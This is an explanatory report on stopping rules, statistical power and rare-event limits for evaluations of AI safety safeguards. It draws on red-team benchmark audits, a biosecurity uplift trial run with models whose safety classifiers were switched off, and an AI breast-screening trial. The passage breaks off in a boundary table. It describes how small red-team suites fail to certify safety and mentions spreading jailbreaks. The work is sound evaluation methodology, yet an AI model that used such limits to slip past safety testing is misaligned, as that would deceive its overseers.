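# Stopping rules for evaluations of AI safety interventions when the harmful outcome is rare

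## What it means to stop a safety test early

Results from a test of an AI system or safeguard usually start to arrive before the test ends. An evaluator who looks at them early must decide whether to end the test, pause it or continue. A stopping rule settles much of this decision before the data come in by specifying which interim results end the test. Most of the theory comes from clinical trials. CISMeF's *Stopping Rules*, an entry in a catalogue of medical terms, reproduces the definition used by the ICH, the body that harmonises standards for drug trials. The definition gives two grounds for stopping: continuing would expose participants to needless risk, or the effect is already so large that further data are unnecessary.

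Deciding whether to stop a test early is harder when the harm is rare. An interim look is an analysis of the results before the planned end of the test. If a harm affects a few users in every 100,000, an interim look may rest on two or three events, meaning confirmed occurrences of the harm.

Stopping rules are easily confused with fixed sample sizes, release thresholds and "early stopping" in machine learning. Under a stopping rule, a test can end early because of its results, although most rules also set a maximum number of observations. With a fixed sample size, the evaluator chooses the number of observations in advance and ends the test there whatever the results are. A release threshold is a level of measured risk above which a developer will not ship a model. "Release only if fewer than 5 users in 100,000 come to harm" is a threshold, and it doesn't specify how many users the evaluator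 must observe before concluding that the rate is that low. In early stopping, engineers stop training a model once its error on held-out data stops falling, so that it does not merely memorise its training examples. A stopping rule for an evaluation doesn't change the model, only how much evidence the evaluator collects about it.

### Where the question arises

The cheapest kind of safety test runs the same prompts through a model many times, because its answers vary. *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a software tool for this called optstop. The post uses "trial" to mean a single run of the model, and the sample size is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of repetitions. In this kind of safety test, an event is a response that graders confirm as harmful, and stopping means no longer running a prompt or group of prompts. The tool stops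 when the credible interval, the range in which the true rate probably lies, is narrow enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because the test may be meant to find a single rare success.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of failure settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt and proposes stopping once they do. But if a failure occurs once in 10,000 responses, 50 samples will contain no failures more than 99% of the time, and the estimate will settle at zero.

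A randomised trial is an experiment in which chance decides which people use a system with the safeguard and which use it without. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, describes a trial at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya, where a language model assisted some clinical officers and not others. The researchers randomised the officers and grouped patients by officer. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the assisted group and 94 of 4,654 in the other. That is about one patient in fifty, so more than 9,000 patients produced fewer than 200 events. Many trials are far smaller. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a two-week comparison of two versions of a therapy chatbot on 160 users, too few to reveal a harm that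 affects one user in 10,000. Stopping a randomised trial can mean closing it to new participants, and it can also mean taking those already enrolled off the inferior option.

A staged rollout gives a new version to a small share of users and then to larger shares while the developer watches for harm. The natural unit is an episode, such as one conversation or one task that an agent carries out, and an event is an episode that ends in confirmed harm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) models deployment as a finite series of episodes with yes-or-no safety outcomes and gives a test for whether the event rate has risen above a preregistered reference rate. *agent-risk* (2026) instead gives a sequential test on live data that can certify a changed agent as acceptable. The test caps the probability of certifying the agent when the chance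 of harm in every episode is at or above the limit.

Stopping a rollout can mean freezing the expansion or restoring the old version, or it can mean the opposite, ending the monitoring period and releasing the system to everyone. A pause rule instead suspends a test for review after a specified event, without deciding whether the test ends. Unless the developer assigns users at random, a rollout has no proper comparison group, so a change in the harm rate may only reflect a change in who is using the system.

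### False positives, power and p-values

Even if a safeguard does nothing, the groups with and without it can have different numbers of events by chance, and occasionally the gap will be wide enough to look like an effect. Finding a difference when none exists is a false positive. The probability of this is called the false-positive rate, type I error rate, or alpha, and by convention researchers usually hold it to 5%. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when it exists, and planners commonly aim for 80% or 90%.

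The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the safeguard made no difference. A p-value of 0.03 means that a useless safeguard would produce a gap at least this large 3 times in 100. It is often misread as a 3% chance that the safeguard is useless. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level declares a difference whenever the p-value is below 0.05. If the evaluator tests only once, at the planned end, the false-positive rate is 5%.

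### Why repeated looks raise the false-positive rate

A significance test's stated false-positive rate no longer holds if the evaluator repeats the test as data accumulate and stops at the first significant result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how fast that rate rises with repeated testing when two treatments are equally good and the tests come at equal intervals.

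| Looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the same 14% for four interim looks and a final one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline on reporting randomised trials, gives about 19% for five interim analyses, but Pocock's table lists that value for ten looks.

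Five separate experiments, each tested at the 5% level, would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵). For five looks at a single trial, the chance is 14%, which is lower but still above 5%. It is lower because each look includes all the data from the one before, so the results are correlated. *Early Stopping*, a chapter of statistics course notes, gives the correlation between the test statistics at looks j and k as √(j/k), which is 0.45 for the first and fifth looks and 0.89 for the fourth and fifth.

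A random walk shows where the extra error comes from. The walk starts at zero and takes one step after each batch of users, up if the batch favoured the safeguard and down if it went the other way. Stronger results give longer steps. If the safeguard has no effect, steps up and down are equally likely. When the steps are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the walk's typical distance from zero after k batches is √k, and the result is significant in the ordinary 5% test if the walk is more than 1.96√k from zero. That limit is 1.96 after one batch, 2.77 after two and 4.38 after five.

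A single test after the fifth batch depends only on where the walk is then, and 5% of walks are outside the limit. An evaluator who looks after every batch and stops at the first crossing also counts walks that crossed earlier but would have come back inside by the fifth batch. These add 9 percentage points, bringing the total to 14%. Relative to √k, the swings of a random walk keep growing, though extremely slowly, so with unlimited looks every walk eventually crosses the limit.

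Real trial results fluctuate in this way too. Pocock took a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma and worked out what five looks at the data would have found. At the first look, tumours had shrunk in 3 of 14 patients on one combination and 5 of 11 on the other. By the third, the response rates were nearly equal, at 45% and 47%. At the fifth, they were 34% and 53%, and the ordinary p-value was below 0.05. Pocock judged the result "interesting but inconclusive" rather than significant, because each test must meet a stricter standard when there are five looks.

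This arithmetic also applies outside medicine. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, warns that the usual guarantees do not hold for "a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good". The exact figure of 14% depends on the test statistic being approximately normal. Pocock found broadly similar results for other kinds of outcome, but when a look is based on only two or three events, the approximation is poor and the true error rate can differ from the table.

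### The safeguard trial

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company has built a safeguard for its chatbot and assigns users at random, half to the chatbot with the safeguard and half to the one without it. Without the safeguard, 10 in 100,000 users suffer a certain severe harm during the trial. The company hopes the safeguard will cut this to 5 in 100,000, a rate ratio (the harm rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it) of 0.5.

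If the safeguard works as hoped, the company should expect about 10 events among 100,000 users without it and 5 among 100,000 users with it. At the first of five equally spaced looks at the data, it should expect 2 and 1. One more event could then make the groups equal or double the gap. The company would need several hundred thousand users in each group to detect the hoped-for difference reliably.

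The invented problem has real counterparts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports, citing OpenAI, that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That rate, 150 in 100,000, is well above the one in the example, but it measures warning signs in conversations, not injuries or deaths. OpenAI cautions in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can greatly change the numbers it reports. The same problem affects a comparison of two groups if reviewers classify doubtful cases differently in each.

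OpenAI has described a safeguard against self-harm and harm to others that uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the summaries. This is useful evidence about side effects, but finding out whether the safeguard prevents harm requires counting harms.

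### From ordnance to AI evaluation

The theory of early stopping began with weapons testing in the Second World War. In Milton Friedman's account, reproduced in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a US Navy captain told W. Allen Wallis that a test with a fixed number of rounds could be wasteful, because an experienced ordnance officer might see after a few hundred that the new method was plainly better or worse. Friedman and Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) describes the wartime work of Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, to which all three belonged. Wald proposed computing, after every observation, the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. The tester stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit and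 otherwise takes another observation.

Medicine took up sequential analysis for a different, ethical reason. Patients usually enter a trial one after another, which suits the method, but the statistician Peter Armitage thought it more important to avoid any unnecessary use of inferior treatments (quoted in Anscombe, 1963). However, in a survey that Pocock reported in 1978, investigators in 33 of 40 cancer trials had analysed their results while the trial was running, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Pocock knew of no cancer trial that had successfully carried out a formal sequential design. He recommended a limited number of planned analyses instead, each at a stricter significance level. Medlin, Dennis and colleagues reviewed sequential analysis in US defence testing, where the method began, and judged that the field has made little use of it lately.

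AI evaluators have begun to adopt these methods, and much of the work dates from 2026. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies sequential testing to model evaluation, drawing on the clinical-trial literature. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), the paper behind optstop, Pilditch instead stops when an estimate is precise enough, without testing a hypothesis. The evidence so far is mostly about efficiency. AISI tried its tool on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, where success and failure are both common enough to count quickly, unlike a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

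### Reasons to stop early, and reasons to go on

The strongest reason to stop is that people are being hurt. If the safeguard in the example works, every 100,000 users without it suffer about five harms it would have prevented. If it backfires, it harms the users who have it. Stopping early also lets the company give a useful safeguard to everyone sooner, including people outside the trial.

The other common reason to stop early is to save resources. Some frontier evaluations now consume hundreds of millions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), according to AISI, and optstop saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs in its tests. Those plans called for ten repetitions of each of 200 items, and AISI notes that a leaner design would save less. The savings in clinical trials are smaller. By Pocock's calculations, a trial with five planned looks at the data needs about 31% fewer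 patients on average than a trial with one look at the end, if the treatments differ as much as the planners supposed. However, its maximum size is about 20% larger, and it will usually reach that maximum if the treatments do not differ.

The first reason not to stop early is that the conclusion may be wrong, and checking the results repeatedly increases that risk unless the stopping rule allows for it. Stopping early also leaves less evidence about outcomes other than the one that triggered the stop. The company might learn that severe harms fell without learning whether the safeguard drives distressed users to other chatbots, or whether its effect fades after a month.

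Late reports are another hazard. Because of delays in the lymphoma trial, the investigators did not analyse the final response data until more than a year after the last patient had entered. Severe harm to a chatbot user may likewise take weeks to surface and longer to confirm, so a group can appear safe at an interim analysis only because its reports have not yet arrived.

Some objections to stopping early are especially strong for AI systems. Two runs of the same evaluation can end at different points because the stopping point depends on the results, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* lists this as a threat to reproducibility. Pilditch warns that stopping decisions may no longer be valid if the model drifts during the evaluation. A developer can update a chatbot halfway through a trial, whereas a drug remains the same compound throughout. The events before and after the update then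 describe two different systems.

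## What few or no events can show

Even a large trial can provide little evidence about a safeguard when the harm is rare. Suppose a trial has 100,000 users in each group, and 10 users without the safeguard and 5 users with it are harmed. Almost all the evidence about the safeguard's effect comes from those 15 events. The outcomes of the other 199,985 users show that the harm is rare in both groups, but add almost no evidence about whether it is rarer in one than in the other.

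When two groups are the same size and the harm is rare, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is approximately √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. For 5 and 10 events, the standard error is 0.55, which gives a 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) of 0.17 to 1.46 around the observed ratio of 0.5. The safeguard might prevent five harms in six, or it might increase harm by almost half. Because the formula does not include the number of users, the interval would be the same if the 15 events had come from two million users. With 50 and 100 events, it would narrow to 0.36 to 0.70.

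### When nothing has happened

This formula fails when a group has no events, because 1/0 has no value. An evaluator can still calculate an upper 95% limit on the harm rate. If each trial, meaning one user or one run of a prompt, has probability p of ending in harm, the probability of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. At any higher rate, n trials without harm would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

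Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is close to 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when colleagues reported complication rates of zero. They gave it for samples larger than 30. With only 10 patients, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

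Suppose the first 20,000 users with the safeguard come to no harm. The upper limit on the rate of harm is then 15 in 100,000, which is higher than the rate without the safeguard. To bring the limit down to the hoped-for 5 in 100,000, the company would need 60,000 users and no events. But even if the safeguard worked exactly as hoped, there would be an average of three events among 60,000 users, and only a 5% chance of none.

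The rule of three limits the underlying event rate, not the number of events in a future sample. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, correct the belief that three is also a reasonable upper limit for that number. If the true rate is at the limit of 3/n, another n trials will produce more than three events about 35% of the time.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the harm rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it in later decisions to be conservative may backfire. If the company has tried the safeguard on 10,000 users without an event, the upper limit is 30 in 100,000. If the company treated that limit as the safeguard's harm rate, it would reject the safeguard in favour of a chatbot known to harm 10 in 100,000, although nothing in the data suggests that the safeguard is worse.

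Multiplying (1 − p) by itself n times is valid only if every trial has the same probability of harm and the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about another. These assumptions are often doubtful for AI evaluations.

### How many users the safeguard trial needs

Suppose a user in the safeguard trial is harmed, and we don't yet know which group they were in. The groups are the same size, so if the safeguard does nothing, the probability that the user had the safeguard is 1/2. If the safeguard halves the harm, the group without it has, on average, two events for every one in the other group, so the probability is 1/3. Each event is then like a coin toss, and the company has to find out whether the coin lands on "safeguard" half the time or a third of the time.

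For 90% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of tosses required is approximately

[(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 1.28 × √(1/3 × 2/3)) ÷ (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 90.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 1.28 from the 90% power. With 90 events, the reduction in harm is statistically significant if 35 or fewer occur in the safeguard group. A safeguard that halves the harm would have 30 events in that group on average. The harm rate across both groups would average 7.5 in 100,000, so 90 events would require about 1.2 million users, or 600,000 in each group. If the company accepted 80% power, it would need 68 events and about 910,000 users.

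These numbers depend heavily on how well the safeguard works. The table keeps the harm rate without the safeguard at 10 in 100,000 and power at 90%, with a single analysis at the end.

| True rate ratio | Events needed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 19 | about 320,000 |
| 0.5 | about 90 | about 1.2 million |
| 0.75 | about 510 | about 5.8 million |

The harm rate without the safeguard is a guess. If it is really 5 in 100,000, 1.2 million users will produce only 45 events and the power will fall to about 60%. The company can avoid this loss of power by planning to enroll users until 90 events have occurred. Progress at an interim look is then measured by the information fraction, the number of events so far divided by 90. After 18 events it is 20%, however many users have enrolled.

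### Nine people in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that recorded far fewer events than planned. The trial tested whether language models help novices acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of the time with their safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

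In the group with the models, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed all three, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. If two more people with the models had finished, their group's rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut completion by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

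The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. Those rates would have produced about 45 completions, five times as many as they observed. They calculated afterwards that, at the rate seen in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. All the participants started together and the sessions ended after eight weeks, so the researchers could not wait for more completions. They recommend longer trials, or larger pilot studies to estimate success rates better.

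The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the AI models gave no help. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that the AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate draws on many more successes than the main outcome does, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

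### What a clean benchmark is worth

Many safety tests have no comparison group. A developer runs a fixed set of prompts through one model and counts the harmful outputs, hoping to find none. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change beliefs about the harm rate. Kaur defines an evaluation's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds that the harm rate is elevated rather than acceptable, within a fixed testing budget. Kaur says the mathematics is elementary and goes back to the 1983 work behind the rule of three.

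Call the elevated rate p and the acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. In Kaur's examples r is 0.5, so the question is whether the model has the higher rate or half of it. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and smaller values favour the acceptable rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally probable would lower their probability for the elevated rate from 50% to about 43%.

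One harmful output in 520 gives a ratio of 1.54 at the same rates, which shifts the odds somewhat further and in the opposite direction. The ratios below are for 520 prompts, converted from Kaur's figures in bits.

| Elevated rate (acceptable rate is half) | Clean result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by | One harmful output multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
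| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

Zero harmful outputs and one harmful output are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is approximately ln(1/r) ÷ [2n(1 − r)], where n is the number of prompts and r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated rate. For 520 prompts and r = 1/2, this is 133 in 100,000. One harmful output is stronger evidence than none only below this rate. Kaur stresses that at an elevated rate of 1 in 100, zero harmful outputs carry 1.4 times the evidence of one. However, both results then favour the acceptable rate, because a model with the elevated rate should have produced about five harmful outputs. For 520 prompts, one harmful output stops being evidence of danger once the elevated rate reaches about 267 in 100,000.

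Kaur also derives the lowest harm rate that a benchmark can certify. If a clean result must multiply the odds by τ or less, and the budget allows at most N independent trials, the rate must be above approximately −ln τ ÷ [N(1 − r)]. To halve the odds with 520 prompts, the rate must be above 267 in 100,000. With 100,000 prompts, it can be as low as 1.4 in 100,000. The choice of τ depends on the stakes. A regulator who begins with even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay should require τ = 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000, which is the rate without the safeguard in the running example.

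These sample sizes assume a clean result, but a model with an acceptable rate will often produce at least one harmful output. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 200, a model at that rate has only about a 7% chance of getting through 520 prompts without one. More generally, when r is 0.5 and a benchmark is just large enough for a clean result to cut the odds tenfold, an acceptable model will get a clean result about one time in ten. Evaluators therefore need to decide in advance what to do after one, two or three harmful outputs. They can use the same likelihood ratio for these results, since each harmful output multiplies the odds by roughly 1/r, which is 2 here. Wald proposed computing this ratio after every observation, and an evaluator can do the same to test step by step whether a dangerous capability is absent.

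### The audit of eight suites

Kaur calculated how likely each of eight evaluation suites would be to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. This probability, the power, ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench had 22.6% and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 18.7%. Reaching 80% power in a one-sided test would take about 3,679 prompts per model, and the two models compared would produce about 55 harmful outputs in total. When the initial harm rate was 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

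Ruling out a high harm rate in a single model takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, a suite of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no harmful outputs, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, AdvBench would find no harmful outputs 59.4% of the time.

For the audit, Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit shows that these suites are too small to support claims about rare harms, but it doesn't rank their quality.

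Testing by skilled attackers can be an alternative to a larger benchmark, because the same mathematics applies to any way of provoking harm. Kaur gives an invented example in which a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one attempt by the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, five failed attempts would provide less evidence than the single failure in the first case. Estimating real success rates requires tests on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report them.

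### Are the trials independent?

The rule of three, the calculation for the safeguard trial and Kaur's formulas all assume independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the rest. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between responses within it. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. If no harmful responses occur, the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, it is about 2%. Kaur considers the ordinary formula a rough guide when used with the reduced number, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

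Kaur found an example in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older chatbot. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts and found 4 for which it gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and for one of the four prompts about half of the responses were affected. Users receive individual responses, but the published numbers are not enough to calculate the harm rate per response. Trials depend on each other more strongly when attackers adapt each prompt to the last reply, so Kaur counts a whole campaign of such prompts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred of them.

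Randomising users makes it more plausible that events are independent, because one user's crisis rarely causes another's, but it doesn't guarantee it. All the users in a group talk to the same model, and a jailbreak that spreads through an online forum could cause several events in a week. Those events would share one underlying failure, so the calculation for 90 events would overstate what the company had learned. Classification errors are a separate problem, because even a few mistakes by an automated judge can outnumber the true events.

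Even when test prompts are fully independent, the results bound the harm rate only for prompts like those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

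### Counting something more common

When a harm is too rare to count, an evaluator can count something that usually comes before it. This may be an earlier step toward the harm or a near miss, such as a conversation that showed clear danger but ended without injury. OpenAI reported that 150 in 100,000 ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a week, which is 15 times the harm rate in the safeguard trial. If signs were that common in the trial and the safeguard halved them, the company would have 90 events after about 80,000 users instead of 1.2 million.

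Measuring signs of harm instead of the harm itself saves time only if a change in the signs reflects a change in the harm. Kaur, citing the statistician Ross Prentice's work on medical trials, accepts a substitute only if it predicts the real outcome in the population of interest. Even a good predictor can fail if the safeguard changes the signs directly. Users who dislike the safeguard's replies might stop mentioning their distress, making the signs rarer while the harm continues. A safeguard that asks users openly about self-harm might prompt more explicit statements and appear dangerous even though it is helping.

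The laboratory trial also measured earlier outcomes. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of participants with the models than without had got that far. These 21 results are not independent, because the same people pass through successive steps and an early lead carries forward. Based on how far each participant progressed, the estimated probability that the models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is reasonable evidence that novices got further with the models, but nine completions are too few to show whether they would also have finished more often given more time.

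### Cancers found and cancers missed

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, used a substitute outcome to decide whether to continue. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored the images and sent most of them to one radiologist and those with the highest scores to two. One reader might miss cancers that two would have found. A missed cancer may be found only later, as an "interval cancer" diagnosed between screening rounds, so the main result required at least two years of follow-up.

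In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report an interim safety analysis scheduled for when 80,000 women had enrolled. They used the number of cancers found at screening, which they could count within weeks. They expected about 5 per 1,000 women under standard reading and decided they could halt the trial if the rate in the AI group fell to 3 per 1,000. Among 80,033 women, radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard-reading group, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000. The ratio of the two rates was 1.2 (confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5, p = 0.052), and the trial continued.

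More than three years later, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers among nearly 106,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly ruled it out. By a rough calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20.

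The substitute outcome and the real one both favored AI, but the evidence was stronger for the substitute. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in the full trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers, a clearly significant increase. The 12% reduction in interval cancers, the real outcome, could easily be due to chance.

The halting limit was also much looser than the final standard. Detection could have fallen from 5 per 1,000 to just above 3 without triggering a halt, while the final analysis allowed an excess of only about 0.35 interval cancers per 1,000. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because not every missed cancer appears within two years. Still, the interim rule could catch a large drop in detection but not a modest one that would have failed the final test. The interim check also came late, when at most 26,000 women had yet to enrol.

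A rise in detection is harder to interpret than a fall. Of the 41 additional cancers in the AI group at the interim analysis, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not invaded surrounding tissue. Some such cancers never cause illness, and finding them can lead to needless treatment. Lång and colleagues raised this concern themselves, noting that older detection software had increased the number of in situ cancers found without a matching rise in invasive ones. Tomosynthesis, a form of layered breast X-ray, also finds more cancers but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers. Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, are more confident about MASAI because most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But as Sánchez notes, none of the trial's analyses measured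 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Cancer detection was thus more useful for warning of harm than for measuring success. A steep fall would have meant that radiologists were missing cancers, giving the researchers good reason to stop without waiting two years. The rise they observed justified continuing, but stopping early to adopt the AI procedure would have required evidence about missed cancers that did not yet exist.

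## Boundaries for a planned number of looks

An evaluator who wants to look at the data five times and keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% must require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. In a group-sequential design, the evaluator plans a limited number of looks and sets a boundary for the test statistic at each one. The trial stops at the first look where the statistic passes its boundary. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) describes group-sequential designs as the most widely used adaptive designs in confirmatory clinical trials and cites a review in which about 68% of published group-sequential trials stopped early.

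### The statistic at each look

In the safeguard trial, each event is like a coin toss that lands on one group or the other. If x events have occurred without the safeguard and y with it, the test statistic is

z = (x − y) ÷ √(x + y).

If the safeguard does nothing, z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and with enough events it is approximately normal. A split of 12 events without the safeguard and 6 with it gives z = 6 ÷ √18 = 1.41. In splits written like 12–6, the first number is for the group without the safeguard.

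DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, write the statistic at look k as the sum of the separate statistics for the k batches, divided by √k. The five statistics have a multivariate normal distribution, and because the sums overlap, their correlations are the √(j/k) described earlier. If the safeguard halves the harm, the average split in a batch of 18 events is 12–6, and the expected z rises from 1.41 at the first look to 2.00, 2.45, 2.83 and 3.16 at the later looks.

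Once the joint distribution is known, a computer can calculate the false-positive rate of any set of boundaries. Assuming the safeguard has no effect, it starts with the distribution of z at the first look and removes the part beyond the boundary, which represents trials that stop by mistake. It adds the second batch to the trials that remain, removes those that cross the second boundary, and continues to the last look. The removed parts add up to the overall false-positive rate. The statistician raises or lowers the boundaries until this rate is 5%.

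Many sets of boundaries meet this condition. As Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020) note in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, one equation is not enough to determine several boundary values. The statistician must also choose how strict the early looks should be compared with the later ones.

### Pocock, O'Brien–Fleming and Haybittle–Peto

The table gives the three best-known boundaries for five equally spaced looks and a two-sided test at the 5% level. A trial stops if the absolute value of z equals or exceeds the boundary for that look.

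| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.29 (p < 0.001) |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.29 (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.29 (p < 0.001) |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.29 (p < 0.001) |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 (p < 0.05) |

Pocock's boundary, from 1977, is the same at every look and corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016. A trial can therefore stop early on fairly moderate evidence, but one that reaches the fifth and final look with z = 2.2 has failed, although the same data would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis. According to the University of Washington's course slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023), Pocock himself recommends against the procedure.

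Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that starts very high and falls in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of the look. With five looks, the boundary is 2.04 × √(5/k). Its last value, 2.04, is close to the ordinary 1.96, so a trial that runs to the end loses little by having looked early.

The Haybittle–Peto boundary is simpler. It requires p < 0.001 at every interim look and the ordinary p < 0.05 at the last, which makes the overall false-positive rate slightly higher than 5%. The University of Washington slides describe a version that subtracts the interim thresholds from the final one, so with four interim looks the last look requires p < 0.046. The overall false-positive rate then cannot exceed 5%, regardless of the test or when the looks happen, as long as each p-value is valid on its own.

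### Five looks at the safeguard trial

The company plans to look at the data after 18, 36, 54, 72 and 90 events. If the safeguard halves the harm, about 240,000 users must enroll for every 18 events. The next table converts each boundary into the least lopsided split of events that would stop the trial for benefit. The same splits in reverse would stop it for harm.

| Events | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto, normal approximation | Haybittle–Peto, exact |
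|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15–3 | cannot stop | 16–2 | 17–1 |
| 36 | 26–10 | 28–8 | 28–8 | 29–7 |
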